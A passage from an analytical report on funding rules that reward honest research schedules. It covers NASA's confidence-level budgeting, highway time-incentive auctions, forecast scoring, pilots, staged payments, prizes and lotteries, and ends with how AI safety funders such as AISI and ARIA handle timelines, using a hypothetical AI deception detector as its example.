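2. It adds known risks, and gives optimistic, most likely and pessimistic figures for anything uncertain.
3. Software simulates the project thousands of times.
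4. NASA commits to a budget and launch date that 70 percent of the simulated projects meet together.

NASA budgets for a 70 percent chance of success, gives the project manager at least enough money for a 50 percent chance, and keeps the rest in reserve. Bitten and Hunt, in *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting*, note that managers with spare money tend to find ways to spend it. In their simulations, those levels suited NASA's usual mix of large and small missions, but 55 and 40 percent worked better for a set of identical missions. NASA had historically budgeted at only about 20 percent confidence.

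The foundation could apply the same idea to its corrected forecast for the detector, which gives a 50 percent chance of a result within 6.3 years and a 70 percent chance within 7.3. It could fund the team for 6.3 years and hold back money for one more year.

Early results looked good. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) reports that of the ten projects that had launched after going through the process, five exceeded their development budgets, but only two by more than 10 percent. It also reports that in the previous decade, 85 percent of large projects had gone over budget, by an average of 53 percent.

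But three of the ten had budgets that NASA had reset after earlier problems. The audit lists a 3 percent overrun for the Mars Science Laboratory, which cost 83 percent more to develop than NASA first planned. Most of the other launched projects were fairly small and simple. Managers of the Mars orbiter MAVEN, which came in 17 percent under budget, credited good management and mature technology, not the new process.

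Launch dates since then have been less encouraging. The audit listed 12 projects still in development. The table leaves out an upgrade to ground stations and counts the Moon rocket and its launch facilities as one project, because they first flew together.

| Project | Launch date in the 2015 audit | Actual launch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS planet-hunting telescope | June 2018 | April 2018 | 2 months early |
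| OSIRIS-REx asteroid mission | October 2016 | September 2016 | 1 month early |
| Parker Solar Probe | August 2018 | August 2018 | On time |
| GRACE-FO gravity satellites | February 2018 | May 2018 | 3 months late |
| ICESat-2 ice satellite | June 2018 | September 2018 | 3 months late |
| ICON atmosphere satellite | October 2017 | October 2019 | 24 months late |
| InSight Mars lander | March 2016 | May 2018 | 26 months late |
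| Orion crew capsule | April 2023 | April 2026 | 36 months late |
| James Webb Space Telescope | October 2018 | December 2021 | 38 months late |
| Space Launch System and ground systems | November 2018 | November 2022 | 48 months late |

Only three of the ten met their dates, when a reliable 70 percent rule should have produced about seven. The list includes NASA's most difficult programmes, and some delays had causes that planners could hardly have modelled. InSight missed its launch window because of a leaking instrument and waited 26 months for the next one. But a confidence level is meant to allow for surprises, and these dates did not allow for enough of them.

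The auditors had identified a likely reason, which is that the simulations depended on the project teams' own schedules and risk estimates. These had significant weaknesses in five of the nine projects that the auditors examined closely. Several teams had used the analysis to justify the figure they already had. The auditors recommended that NASA require historical data in the simulations.

Park found a similar problem in American transport. Planners there also used simulations and aimed for a 70 percent chance of staying within budget, but only 53 percent of 68 projects did. A foundation that asks applicants for a range of dates should therefore check that range against past results.

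### Research without close precedents

Few funders have a large set of projects that resemble a proposed long shot. According to the 2020 transport study, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for useful conclusions, though De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for this.

Even a few projects can help if they are truly comparable. Suppose the foundation finds only five, and the true median for such projects is 10 years, with a spread of 0.4. The typical duration of the five will usually fall between 7 and 14 years. If the foundation allows for this uncertainty, that range gives a corrected forecast of about 5.2 to 7.1 years for a four-year promise. If it knew the median exactly, the forecast would be 6.3 years, so a small sample gives a better forecast than the promise alone.

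Deciding which projects are comparable is harder. Nobody has built the foundation's detector before, but other teams have built the first working versions of other research tools. The Treasury's guidance groups novel projects together because they are novel. It classes innovative or mostly unique buildings as "non-standard" and puts "leading edge" projects in the category with the highest uplift. Applicants may object that their project is different from all of these, but Cantarelli and colleagues point out that planners often say this about projects with many precedents.

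Less comparable precedents should make the foundation less certain, but they don't always justify a longer forecast. If the spread of past durations and the applicant's error both double to 0.8, the corrected median is still 6.3 years. The chance of a result within 5 years rises from 20 to 34 percent, and the chance of needing more than 10 years rises from 5 to 21 percent. A foundation with a firm deadline might accept that risk, but one paying salaries until the project finishes would need a larger reserve.

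New projects may also take less time than older ones did because of AI assistance. In Qian and colleagues' 2026 study, AI-assisted NIH projects had slightly higher early output, which is some evidence for this.

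## Which funding rules would make an honest schedule pay?

An applicant has a reason to take a year off the promised schedule when

added chance of winning × value of the grant > expected later penalty

The penalty might be a fine, a lost second grant or a damaged reputation. Only winners can face it, so the expected penalty is the chance of winning with the shorter promised schedule multiplied by what such a winner expects to lose.

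The applicant in the earlier example expected to need 8 years but raised the chance of winning from 20 to 27 percent by promising 6. If the grant is worth 100 units to the applicant, the shorter promise raises the expected payoff by 0.07 × 100 = 7 units. A penalty would cancel that gain if winners expected it to take away 7 / 0.27 ≈ 26 units, about a quarter of the grant's value. NASA's staff, with their "Hubble Psychology", expected no such penalty.

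For a long shot, the penalty would have to be far larger. Nine in ten projects like the foundation's deception detector never produce a result that could be late. If the foundation penalises lateness only when a project succeeds, a grant winner is a tenth as likely to face the penalty. The penalty would therefore have to be about 260 units, or 2.6 times the value of the grant, and few universities would agree to that.

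Sincere optimists don't make this calculation. Someone who promises 6 years and believes it expects to avoid the penalty, however large it is. So a rule that only removes the reward for shading won't lengthen their promised schedules, though it may still protect the foundation from relying on them.

| Rule | What it changes in the condition | Effect on sincere optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the date out of the score | Added chance of winning | Same promise, but no advantage from it |
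| Use outsiders' estimates | Added chance of winning | The foundation has a better date to plan with |
| Score forecasts later | Penalty | They may learn from their scores |
| Keep track records | Penalty | The foundation can correct their next promise |
| Require a pilot | Added chance of winning | They may revise the date before applying |
| Pay in stages | Value of the grant and penalty | Same promise, but a smaller loss if it is wrong |
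| Offer a prize | Removes the promise | They pay for their own delays |
| Draw lots among good proposals | Added chance of winning | Same promise, but less advantage from it |

### Taking the date out of the competition

The simplest rule is to announce that reviewers will not see promised dates or score speed. Applicants then gain nothing by promising unrealistically early dates, since doing so does not raise their chance of winning. This holds even if the foundation never penalises anyone. The foundation also stops choosing projects because their applicants underestimated the time needed.

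Other parts of a proposal can still reveal its dates. A budget with four years of salaries, for example, reveals a four-year plan. Even under a fixed term, an applicant can promise too much work. The foundation could ask for costs per year and a list of tasks without dates, but it would also have to stop reviewers from rewarding applicants who list more work than they can finish in the term.

The foundation can't ignore timing altogether, because a late detector is worth much less than a timely one, but it can get the estimate from someone other than the applicant. But in a small field, many of the people who could judge how long the work will take are applying for the same money, and they would gain by adding years to a rival's schedule. Carnehl and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment and a field experiment in which people misreported when evaluating their peers.

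One proposed remedy is to divide the applicants at random into evaluators and candidates. Only the evaluators' opinions count, and only the candidates can win. A foundation with 20 applicants and enough money for two separate grants could form two groups of ten and have each group estimate the other's schedules. No applicant could then improve their own chances by judging someone else's project unfairly.

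Evaluators from the same field may share its optimism, so they should start from the results of past projects. The foundation might also discount outside estimates, as the managers of the Mars Science Laboratory did. It could guard against this by deciding, before anyone sees the outside estimate, how that estimate will affect the score.

### What happened on California's highways

Road building provides the best field evidence on combining competition over time with a charge for lateness. In an A+B auction, each company bids a price (A) and a number of days (B). The highway department gives each day a dollar value, to reflect the cost of roadworks to drivers, adds the value of the days to the price, and chooses the lowest total. If a day is worth $15,000, a bid of $10 million and 200 days totals $13 million and loses to a bid of $10.5 million and 140 days, which totals $12.6 million. The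 winner receives the price it bid and pays for each day it takes beyond the number it bid.

In *Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives*, Lewis and Bajari (2011) compared similar contracts with and without time incentives that California's transport department awarded between 2003 and 2008. Companies finished 30 to 40 percent faster under the contracts with incentives. The department paid more for these contracts, but commuters gained more than the extra cost. Lewis and Bajari estimated that using the most efficient version of the design for every contract would have produced a net gain of nearly 22 percent of the contracts' total value.

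This is a result about actual durations, so the companies weren't just promising less time. Whether such an auction also makes the promises honest depends on the size of the fine. In the example, adding a day to the bid worsens the company's total by $15,000 for certain, and saves one day's fine if the work is still unfinished by then. If the company can't change how fast it works, its best bid is the number of days at which

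chance of being late = 15,000 / daily fine

With a daily fine of $30,000, the company's best bid is its honest median estimate, the date it thinks it has an even chance of meeting. With a fine of $60,000, it should allow more time and bid a date it expects to miss only a quarter of the time. A fine of $15,000 or less is too small to remove the incentive to understate its schedule, so the company should bid the fewest days the department will accept, however long it expects to take.

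Researchers control much less of how long their work takes than highway contractors do. Lewis and Bajari's *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk* uses day-by-day records from Minnesota highway contracts to provide evidence of moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. Contractors can respond to a deadline by working longer hours or hiring another crew. Suppose extra staff could speed up only 3 of the detector's 8 years of work, and the rest goes on ideas that fail. Cutting those 3 years by 35 percent would save about one year, or 13 percent of the total, so a fine for lateness would mostly punish bad luck.

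A road builder can also raise its price to cover possible fines, while a researcher usually can't ask for a larger grant to do the same. Research is harder to inspect than a finished road, so a team can meet a date by declaring a weak result finished. Carnehl and colleagues cite a study of structural biology in which researchers completed the projects with the most potential for recognition faster but less well. For a tool meant to detect deception, finishing sooner would not be worth that loss of quality.

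### Scoring forecasts afterwards

The foundation could instead ask each applicant for a probability, such as the chance of a working prototype within two years, and score it once the outcome is known. A common method, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an applicant believes the chance is 30 percent.

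- Saying 30 percent gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.
- Saying 80 percent gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46.

The applicant loses 0.25 points for exaggerating the chance by 50 percentage points, because the rule squares the difference (0.5² = 0.25). An applicant who understated the chance by the same amount would lose just as many points, so the rule penalises padding as well as shading.

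But the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny, only 0.0025 for adding 5 percentage points. If a more hopeful forecast also improves the chance of winning, applicants will always benefit from exaggerating a little. The foundation can avoid this by keeping the forecast out of the selection score and using it only for planning and for the applicant's record.

The foundation could score forecasts about steps in the first year or two, but rarely forecasts about the final result, because most long shots never have one. Scoring the early steps would also give optimists some feedback. In experiments by Buehler and colleagues, students gave longer time estimates when they used their own past record, but not when they knew they might be checked. The foundation should therefore show applicants their earlier scores when it asks for the next forecast.

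### Track records

A record of past promises lets a funder penalise an applicant without a fine, by withholding the next grant. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Maurer and Scotchmer in which researchers can either do the work they were funded for or spend the money on something else. The funder gives everyone a first grant, and later grants only to people who delivered. A researcher does the work if

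λ ≥ r × κ / (v − κ)

Here v is the value of a grant to the researcher, κ is the personal cost of doing the work, λ is the chance in each later period of having another idea worth funding, and r is the discount rate per period. The threat works on people who expect to need the funder again.

The incentive weakens as grants get longer. Suppose v is 100, κ is 60 and the researcher discounts the future by 5 percent a year. λ then has to be at least 0.08 with one-year grants, 0.32 with four-year grants and 0.72 with eight-year grants. The model concerns effort, not forecasts, but a penalty for a false date would weaken in the same way. Researchers can also escape a bad record by applying to another funder, unless funders share their records.

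Track records also help against sincere optimism, because the foundation can lengthen the next forecast of someone who habitually underestimates, but it would need many projects to do this well. Suppose researchers' habits differ by a standard deviation of 0.2 in the natural logarithm of the overrun factor, and luck adds a standard deviation of 0.4 to each project. A researcher whose one project had twice the usual overrun factor should get only about 15 percent added to the next forecast. Four such projects would justify adding 41 percent, but four eight-year projects take up most of a career. Recording interim dates would provide evidence sooner.

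### Pilots

If a funder requires a pilot study, applicants can't stay optimistic by skipping one. The pilot can change a sincere optimist's beliefs, and it makes a knowingly false date harder to defend. NASA's Office of Inspector General similarly said that projects should demonstrate a close prototype of any critical technology before the agency commits to building the whole system.

Pilots can also reduce the care that applicants put into their proposals. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2021), in *A Model of Challenge Funds*, consider many applicants with ideas of varying promise, each of whom decides how much effort to spend on improving a proposal. If there is no pilot, the funder picks the best-looking proposals. If there is a fully rigorous one, the funder learns exactly which projects would succeed. For 1,000 applicants, the formulas in the model give these numbers of successful projects:

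| Grants available | Successes without pilots | Successes with rigorous pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 200 | 179 | 200 |
| 300 | 251 | 226 |
| 500 | 354 | 146 |

Rigorous pilots help if the funder can support fewer than about 28 percent of applicants, and do harm above that. Without a pilot, applicants have to prepare a strong proposal to beat their rivals. With a pilot and plenty of money, even some projects that fail the pilot receive grants, so preparation matters less. Part of the harm depends on the assumption that the funder spends its whole budget. If it refused to fund projects that failed the pilot, 500 available grants would produce 250 successes instead of 146, but 250 is still fewer than without pilots.

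The most selective of the large funders that Myers compared are well below that threshold, so pilots should help them. But the pilots in the model are free and always accurate, and they show whether a project will succeed but not when. A two-month pilot of the detector might test only the easy part.

In Boleslavsky and colleagues' model, when applicants choose their own pilot tests, those with weaker ideas choose the least informative test that would still win them a grant if they passed. The number of successful projects is the same as with no pilots. A foundation that wants to learn whether four years is realistic should therefore specify the test itself, and probably pay for it, since otherwise only rich laboratories could apply.

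### Paying in stages

Paying a grant in stages reduces what an applicant can gain from a false promise. Suppose the foundation pays 25 of the grant's 100 units at the start and the other 75 if the team reaches a milestone on time. An honest applicant, who promises 8 years, has an 80 percent chance of reaching it on time. An applicant who promises 6 years instead has to reach it sooner and has a 40 percent chance.

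- Honest promise: 0.20 × (25 + 0.8 × 75) = 17.0 units
- Shaded promise: 0.27 × (25 + 0.4 × 75) ≈ 14.9 units

If the foundation paid everything at the start, the shaded promise would be worth 27 units and the honest one 20. Paying in stages makes the honest promise worth more than the shaded one, without a fine and whether or not the project eventually succeeds.

Optimists expect to reach the milestone, so they won't change their promise. But if the milestone tests something difficult, the foundation will find out sooner that the promise was wrong. Applicants who write their own milestones can put the easy work first and look punctual for years. NASA has tried to give such checks consequences by requiring project plans to include thresholds that, if missed, trigger consideration of a termination review.

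### Prizes and lotteries

The funder of a prize pays whoever produces the result. Researchers don't have to promise a date, so they have no schedule to misstate, and optimists pay for their own delays. Carnehl and colleagues give the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, which offered money from 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles collected it in 1997, and the funder lost nothing by waiting 89 years.

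Long-shot researchers would struggle to support themselves on prizes. If an attempt costs $1 million and has a one-in-ten chance of success, the prize has to be at least $10 million for a team to expect to break even, and more if rivals might win it first. People with realistic estimates would be most likely to stay away, so the entrants might be even more optimistic than grant applicants. The funder also has to define success in advance, which is easy for a theorem but hard for a detector of deceptive systems, because it might catch today's systems and miss the next generation.

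A foundation can keep awarding grants but weaken the competition for them by using a lottery. If it draws winners at random from all proposals above a set standard, an applicant already above the standard gains nothing by promising an earlier date. An applicant just below it still has a reason to promise an unrealistically early date, though doing so would win only a chance at a grant.

A model by Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, which Carnehl and colleagues also describe, shows why the funder might shortlist less impressive applicants too. Suppose the funder asks whether a project will take less than six years and shortlists everyone who says yes. If it can later take back only 30 percent of a grant's value from a winner who lied, the liar keeps 70 percent. Applicants with longer projects then have reason to tell the truth only if those who say no are at least 70 percent as likely to be shortlisted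 as those who say yes. A funder with weak penalties for lying must therefore limit how much it favours short schedules if it wants honest answers.

The model assumes that the funder eventually learns the truth, but a late result does not reveal it, since honest applicants can be unlucky. Lotteries also have a drawback, as Carnehl and colleagues cite work by Adda and Ottaviani showing that more random selection attracts more weak applications.

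### What penalties could do to research

If the foundation fined late teams but gave no credit for speed, an applicant who expected to take 8 years would do best to promise 20, which would be useless for planning. To prevent this, the foundation would have to pair the fines with a penalty for every extra year promised, as in the highway auctions, or use a scoring rule that counts padding as an error.

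Penalties can also push researchers towards safe work, even if everyone forecasts honestly. An applicant who gives a long shot a 50 percent chance of meeting a date expects a Brier score of 0.25, while one with a routine project and a 95 percent chance expects about 0.05. Comparing their scores would punish the first applicant for choosing uncertain work. The foundation could instead compare each applicant's score with an outsider's score for the same project, since both face the same uncertainty.

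Strict milestones can end good projects early. A sound project with an 80 percent chance of reaching each of three milestones on time has only a 51 percent chance of reaching all three on time. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Manso in which a funder who wants risky work has to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. In another, by Green and Taylor, the funder can't verify an intermediate step, and the best contract sets a soft deadline for that step and a hard one for the whole project. A funder could similarly respond to a missed milestone with an outside review and a new forecast, and cancel the project only if it no longer looks worth its remaining cost.

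Job security also matters. According to Carnehl and colleagues, Myers and Tham's survey suggests that longer grants encourage riskier projects, but only among professors whose jobs are secure. A junior researcher whose career could end over one missed deadline has good reason to avoid long shots under any of these rules.

### Do long shots need optimists?

A more basic objection is that honest schedules would stop good projects from starting. The economist Albert Hirschman made the classic version of this argument in *Development Projects Observed* (1967), after studying 11 projects financed by the World Bank. He thought planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. Because these errors roughly cancel out, people start worthwhile projects that a realistic forecast would have scared them away from. He called this the "hiding hand".

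One of Hirschman's examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, which was supposed to run on nearby bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, 85 percent of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo elsewhere, used lumber and looked for faster-growing species. Hirschman argued that the planners would probably never have proposed the mill if they had foreseen the problem.

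In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested Hirschman's hiding hand on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries. If the hiding hand were typical, Flyvbjerg reasoned, benefits would exceed their forecasts by more than costs did. He found the opposite on average for all eight types of project. Railways, for example, cost 40 percent more than forecast and carried 34 percent fewer passengers. He also faulted Hirschman for choosing cases that fitted the theory, and Hirschman had admitted privately that he wanted "to emphasize unexpected successes".

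Three critics replied in the same journal. Lepenies (2018) argued that Flyvbjerg was wrong to judge qualitative scholarship by the standards of large statistical samples. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, wanted the test to include a project's wider effects on development. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objected that the test left out costs and benefits over a project's whole life, and reported that the hiding hand prevailed among 161 World Bank projects.

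In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) conceded that benefit overruns outweigh cost overruns in about a fifth of projects, but did not accept that this is typical. He cited a review of transport projects in which wider effects, where they existed, usually added only 10 to 20 percent to the benefits. He pointed out that Ika's data were supervisors' recollections on a seven-point scale. Three points counted as failure and four as success, so random answers would have produced a 57 percent success rate.

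That criticism of Ika's data is convincing, but Flyvbjerg's own test also has a weakness, because it measured benefits by use in the first year. Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein acknowledge in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015) that benefits might appear only later. The critics also disagreed with each other about the paper mill, which Lepenies treated as a success and Ika called a disastrous failure. *Abolish, Accept, Apply* (Thiel and Grabher, 2023) describes a later attempt to reconcile the two sides by arguing that both the planning fallacy and the hiding hand occur.

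For infrastructure, Flyvbjerg's argument is stronger, because Hirschman claimed to describe what typically happens. The test is less informative about long-shot research. Unlike a railway's passenger numbers, a discovery's value can be a hundred times what anyone expected, so the average result matters more than the typical one. If four projects begun in ignorance each lose 1 unit and a fifth gains 10, the group gains 6, even though only one project benefited from the hiding hand. Åstebro's inventions had similarly skewed returns. Nobody has shown that such projects started because their schedules were underestimated.

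Even if they were, no one would need to fool the funder. If the foundation knows the detector will take eight years and turns it down, it makes a mistake only if it has undervalued the detector. It could correct that by valuing late results more carefully or by reserving part of its budget for long shots. False dates would get bad projects funded along with good ones and mislead anyone relying on the result.

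### Keeping the leader and ignoring the date

NASA defended its optimism when the auditors criticised it. According to *NASA IG Details Program Management Challenges*, a report on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, the agency's chief engineer, Mike Ryschkewitsch, replied that "the culture of optimism is necessary" for the tasks the country had set it. He added that NASA needed checks and balances to make its plans realistic before work began. The auditors agreed that optimism was essential to missions like NASA's. Neither side compared NASA's projects with similar ones run by more realistic leaders.

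Optimism may still help a leader recruit better staff and keep a team going after several failures, but these benefits do not require the funder to believe the leader's date. The detector's leader could keep 4 years as the team's target while the foundation used its corrected forecast of 7.3 years to decide whether to fund the project, how much money to reserve and what to tell people waiting for the tool.

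This division is hardest to maintain when the project is in trouble. Optimists tend to think success is close and may keep spending against advice, as the optimistic Canadian inventors did. A foundation that funds them should have outsiders judge both how long the work will take and whether to continue it. It should agree on the review dates with the project leader at the start, so that a review doesn't look like a loss of confidence.

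The leader's date can also damage the project itself, as the Swift team found when it rushed ahead of its prototype tests. If a leader hires staff, orders equipment or skips tests because the work is supposed to finish in four years, the foundation can't protect the project just by writing a later date in its own plans. It would also have to review those decisions against the longer schedule. The leader could then still be optimistic about the result but couldn't skip the tests.

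## What do AI safety funders ask about schedules, and what could they change?

Three large funders of AI safety research ask applicants for timelines, but their recent calls mostly offer grants of two and a half years or less. An applicant with a four-year plan for the foundation's deception detector could propose only part of it. The funder would judge whether that part fits the grant, and might never ask when the applicant expects a working detector.

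### What the funders ask

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, whose rules appear in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. Its calls include *Safeguarded AI* (2025), from February of that year, and *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on cybersecurity.

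| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Alignment Project, 2025 | ARIA, February 2025 | ARIA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 6 months to 2 years for a single project | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if AISI pays directly | 27 or 30 months | 10 to 15 months |
| What applicants say about time | A timeline, if their 300-word summary succeeds | Up to 500 words on deliverables and dates | Draft milestones for every quarter | One detailed target and ideas for later ones |
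| Who judges | The funder's staff | AISI researchers shortlist, then an independent panel assesses | Programme Director, with expert reviewers | Programme Director, with expert reviewers |
| Stages | None in the call | Monthly payment after milestone reports | Decision to continue or stop after 12 months | New target every 8 weeks |

Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offers slightly longer grants, lasting one to three years. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also pay for AI safety research, and their rules may differ.

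A two-year grant would cover just over a quarter of the 7.3 years in the detector's corrected forecast. A reviewer could correctly call the two-year plan realistic without knowing that the detector will probably arrive too late. Funders could find out by adding one question to the form: "If the project succeeds, when do you expect the final result, counting any later grants?"

Open Philanthropy's call also set a high bar for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and advised applicants to choose another topic if they could. A higher bar keeps out weak long shots, but it can strengthen the winner's curse if promised dates help moonshots clear it.

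Reviewers for the Alignment Project check whether a team can reach its goals within the proposed time and budget, and a proposal has to pass this test and four others. AISI also told applicants that it had no preference between immediate and longer-term results. If reviewers follow these rules, an applicant with a believable schedule gains little by shortening it.

Before the panel meets, an AISI researcher spends about three weeks helping each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, including its feasibility. The researcher does not sit on the panel, to avoid "advocacy bias". This help could make a schedule more realistic or only more convincing. AISI could find out which by comparing the dates in the first and final applications, and later comparing both with the results.

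The Alignment Project can penalize late work. Teams must finish within the agreed time and warn AISI of likely delays. If a team can't finish, a formal review may lead to the end of funding or a request for a partial refund, unless the team has a valid reason. Payment normally comes after each month's work, so a team that promises milestones it can't reach may run short of cash. These rules discourage shading but give applicants a reason to choose easy milestones.

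ARIA has moved away from long plans. Its *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) asked for a list of known technical risks and a plan covering the whole project, beginning with its first three and six months. In its 2026 call, ARIA asks for a precise first target and then "a credible direction of travel, not a fixed multi-cycle plan". In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying software, a separate team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for choosing the next target.

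ARIA's 2026 call doesn't ask applicants to date distant results, so they gain little by promising an early date. But a team could finish half of its target and then pick an easier target without missing any date. To measure such shortfalls, ARIA would have to record how much of each target the team completed. With three to six teams and roughly five to eight cycles each, it could collect 15 to 48 comparisons of targets with results by the end of 2027.

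### Checking forecasts against results

The Alignment Project team will compare each final report with the outcomes it agreed with the researchers. AISI does not promise in its guidance to publish those comparisons.

Open Philanthropy checked its staff's forecasts in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022). Staff who recommend a grant can attach predictions to it, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false.

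The staff were fairly well calibrated, meaning events happened about as often as they predicted. The main exception was events they thought more than 90 percent likely. There were just eight of these, and only slightly more than half happened.

The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50 percent. The score has three parts:

uncertainty − resolution + calibration error ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004 = 0.217

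Uncertainty depends on how often the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, and here it could have been as high as 0.25. The staff were therefore good at judging how sure to be but weak at telling which predictions would come true, and a funder choosing between long shots needs the second skill more. Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, so they might do better with more time.

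About half of the predictions were for two years ahead or less, and only 13 percent were for four years or more. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. Staff also usually scored their own predictions, and the scored predictions were not a random sample.

The review tests grantmakers' predictions, not applicants' promised dates, and those predictions also covered the funder's other causes, including farm animal welfare. If 100 grantees each promise a milestone within a year, staff give each a 60 percent chance, and 60 succeed, the staff are perfectly calibrated even though 40 grantees missed their dates. To test applicants, the funder could record each applicant's promised date beside the staff's forecast.

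A more recent review by GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, has the same limit. GiveWell had made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and it studied the 198 that already had results. It judged its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work to do. Forecasts with early results are probably mostly short-term, so the score is weak evidence about forecasts for a project lasting several years.

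### What is different about AI safety

AI safety funding differs from public science funding in several ways that could affect schedules. The effects described here are inferences from the funders' rules and evidence in other fields.

Researchers and funders often know one another. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a research training programme, lists pitching neglected work to potential grantees as one of a grantmaker's tasks. One of Coefficient Giving's programme officers previously worked at Apollo Research, a safety research group. In a small field, a researcher who breaks a promise may soon need money from someone who remembers it, especially when grants cover short periods.

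But close relationships can also protect a late project. A grantmaker who suggested the idea may be slow to question its schedule, and colleagues may remember an interesting result better than the date it missed. Estimates are also harder to keep confidential, since a reader might recognise an applicant from a single unusual answer.

Funders may also share applicants' assumptions. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of topics was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Familiarity helps evaluators spot an impossible plan, but if they and the applicant both expect a new method to mature within two years, they won't object to a schedule that depends on it.

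Urgency makes early dates attractive, but it also means a project can lose its value while still on schedule. ARIA's June 2025 call, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £18 million to one organisation to develop the programme's machine-learning tools. Applicants had to choose measures of progress, test off-the-shelf tools on them, and predict improvement over two years, allowing for general advances in AI.

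That last requirement would help with the detector too. Suppose off-the-shelf tools catch 40 percent of deceptive answers today, and the applicant promises 80 percent in two years. If general progress would bring the off-the-shelf tools to 70 percent by then, the project adds only 10 percentage points, and a year's delay could remove that advantage.

ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition before choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, said in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the capabilities ARIA had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. His successor, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA moved the money to the programme's mathematical tools.

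This is an unusually open account of a mistaken forecast, but the forecast was about AI progress, not about when a funded team would finish. The funder had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. According to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, existing application projects kept their planned end dates, and ARIA considered extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. Counting such extensions as delays would make the most successful teams look the furthest behind schedule.

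Few AI safety grants have finished, so funders have little to compare new proposals with. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that its first round, launched in 2025, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. If most last two years or less, their results should be available for comparison by about early 2028. That is well above the 20 to 30 similar projects that British transport analysts considered useful, but these projects vary widely. Their results would also show only how two-year plans slip, not how long a ten-year programme takes to finish.

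### One application from promise to result

Suppose the foundation receives 30 applications, including the one that promises a deception detector in four years. It could handle the schedule as follows:

1. **Confidential estimate.** Someone with no vote on the grants asks all 30 applicants when they think they have an even chance of a result, assuming success. The decision makers see only the average difference from the promised schedules. Private estimates turn out to be a third longer, so the foundation reads four years as 5.3.
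2. **Outside estimate.** Two researchers who have not applied and don't work with the team look for similar finished projects before they see the promised date. They estimate a median of 10 years.
3. **Corrected distribution.** The foundation gives the two figures equal weight. If the project succeeds, there is a one-in-ten chance of a result within 5.1 years, an even chance within 7.3 and a nine-in-ten chance within 10.5.
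4. **Decision.** The foundation turns down the four-year grant but offers money for the first year.
5. **First milestone.** By the end of that year, the team has to catch deception in AI models that someone else trained to deceive. Both sides agree on the pass mark in advance. The team, the outsiders and the foundation's staff each write down the chance of passing.
6. **Recorded outcome.** The foundation keeps the original promise, all the forecasts, and the reason for every change of date. It updates the record until the team finishes or stops.

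The decision in step 4 uses the original payoffs of 100 units for a detector within six years and 10 for a later one. The corrected chance of meeting that deadline is 24 percent, so a successful project is worth about 32 units on average. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the long shot is worth 3.2 units on average, less than the duller project's 5.

Paying for one year first can still be worthwhile. Suppose the year uses a fifth of the money, and the rest would buy 4 units' worth of the duller work. A project that would eventually succeed has a 90 percent chance of passing the milestone, and one that would fail has a 20 percent chance. Overall, 27 percent of such projects pass, and a third of those go on to succeed. After a pass, the long shot is worth about 32 / 3 = 10.7 units, so the whole plan is worth

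0.27 × 10.7 + 0.73 × 4 ≈ 5.8 units

That beats both the duller project and the full four-year grant. But if projects that would fail had a 50 percent chance of passing the milestone, the plan would be worth only 4.7, and the foundation should choose the duller project. The milestone is useful only if it is hard enough to stop most projects that won't work.

The staff time is modest for a large grant. The hours below are rough guesses for a round in which the foundation shortlists six applications and funds two.

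| Step | Staff hours per application | Outsiders' hours per application | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential estimate | 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| Outside estimate | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Corrected distribution | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| First milestone | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Recorded outcome, over eight years | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The round would take about 61 hours of staff time and 48 hours from outsiders, plus perhaps a week at the start to find out how long past projects took. Taking one application through all six steps would take 23.5 hours, which costs $2,350 at $100 an hour. That is less than 0.25 percent of a $1 million grant but nearly 5 percent of a $50,000 one.

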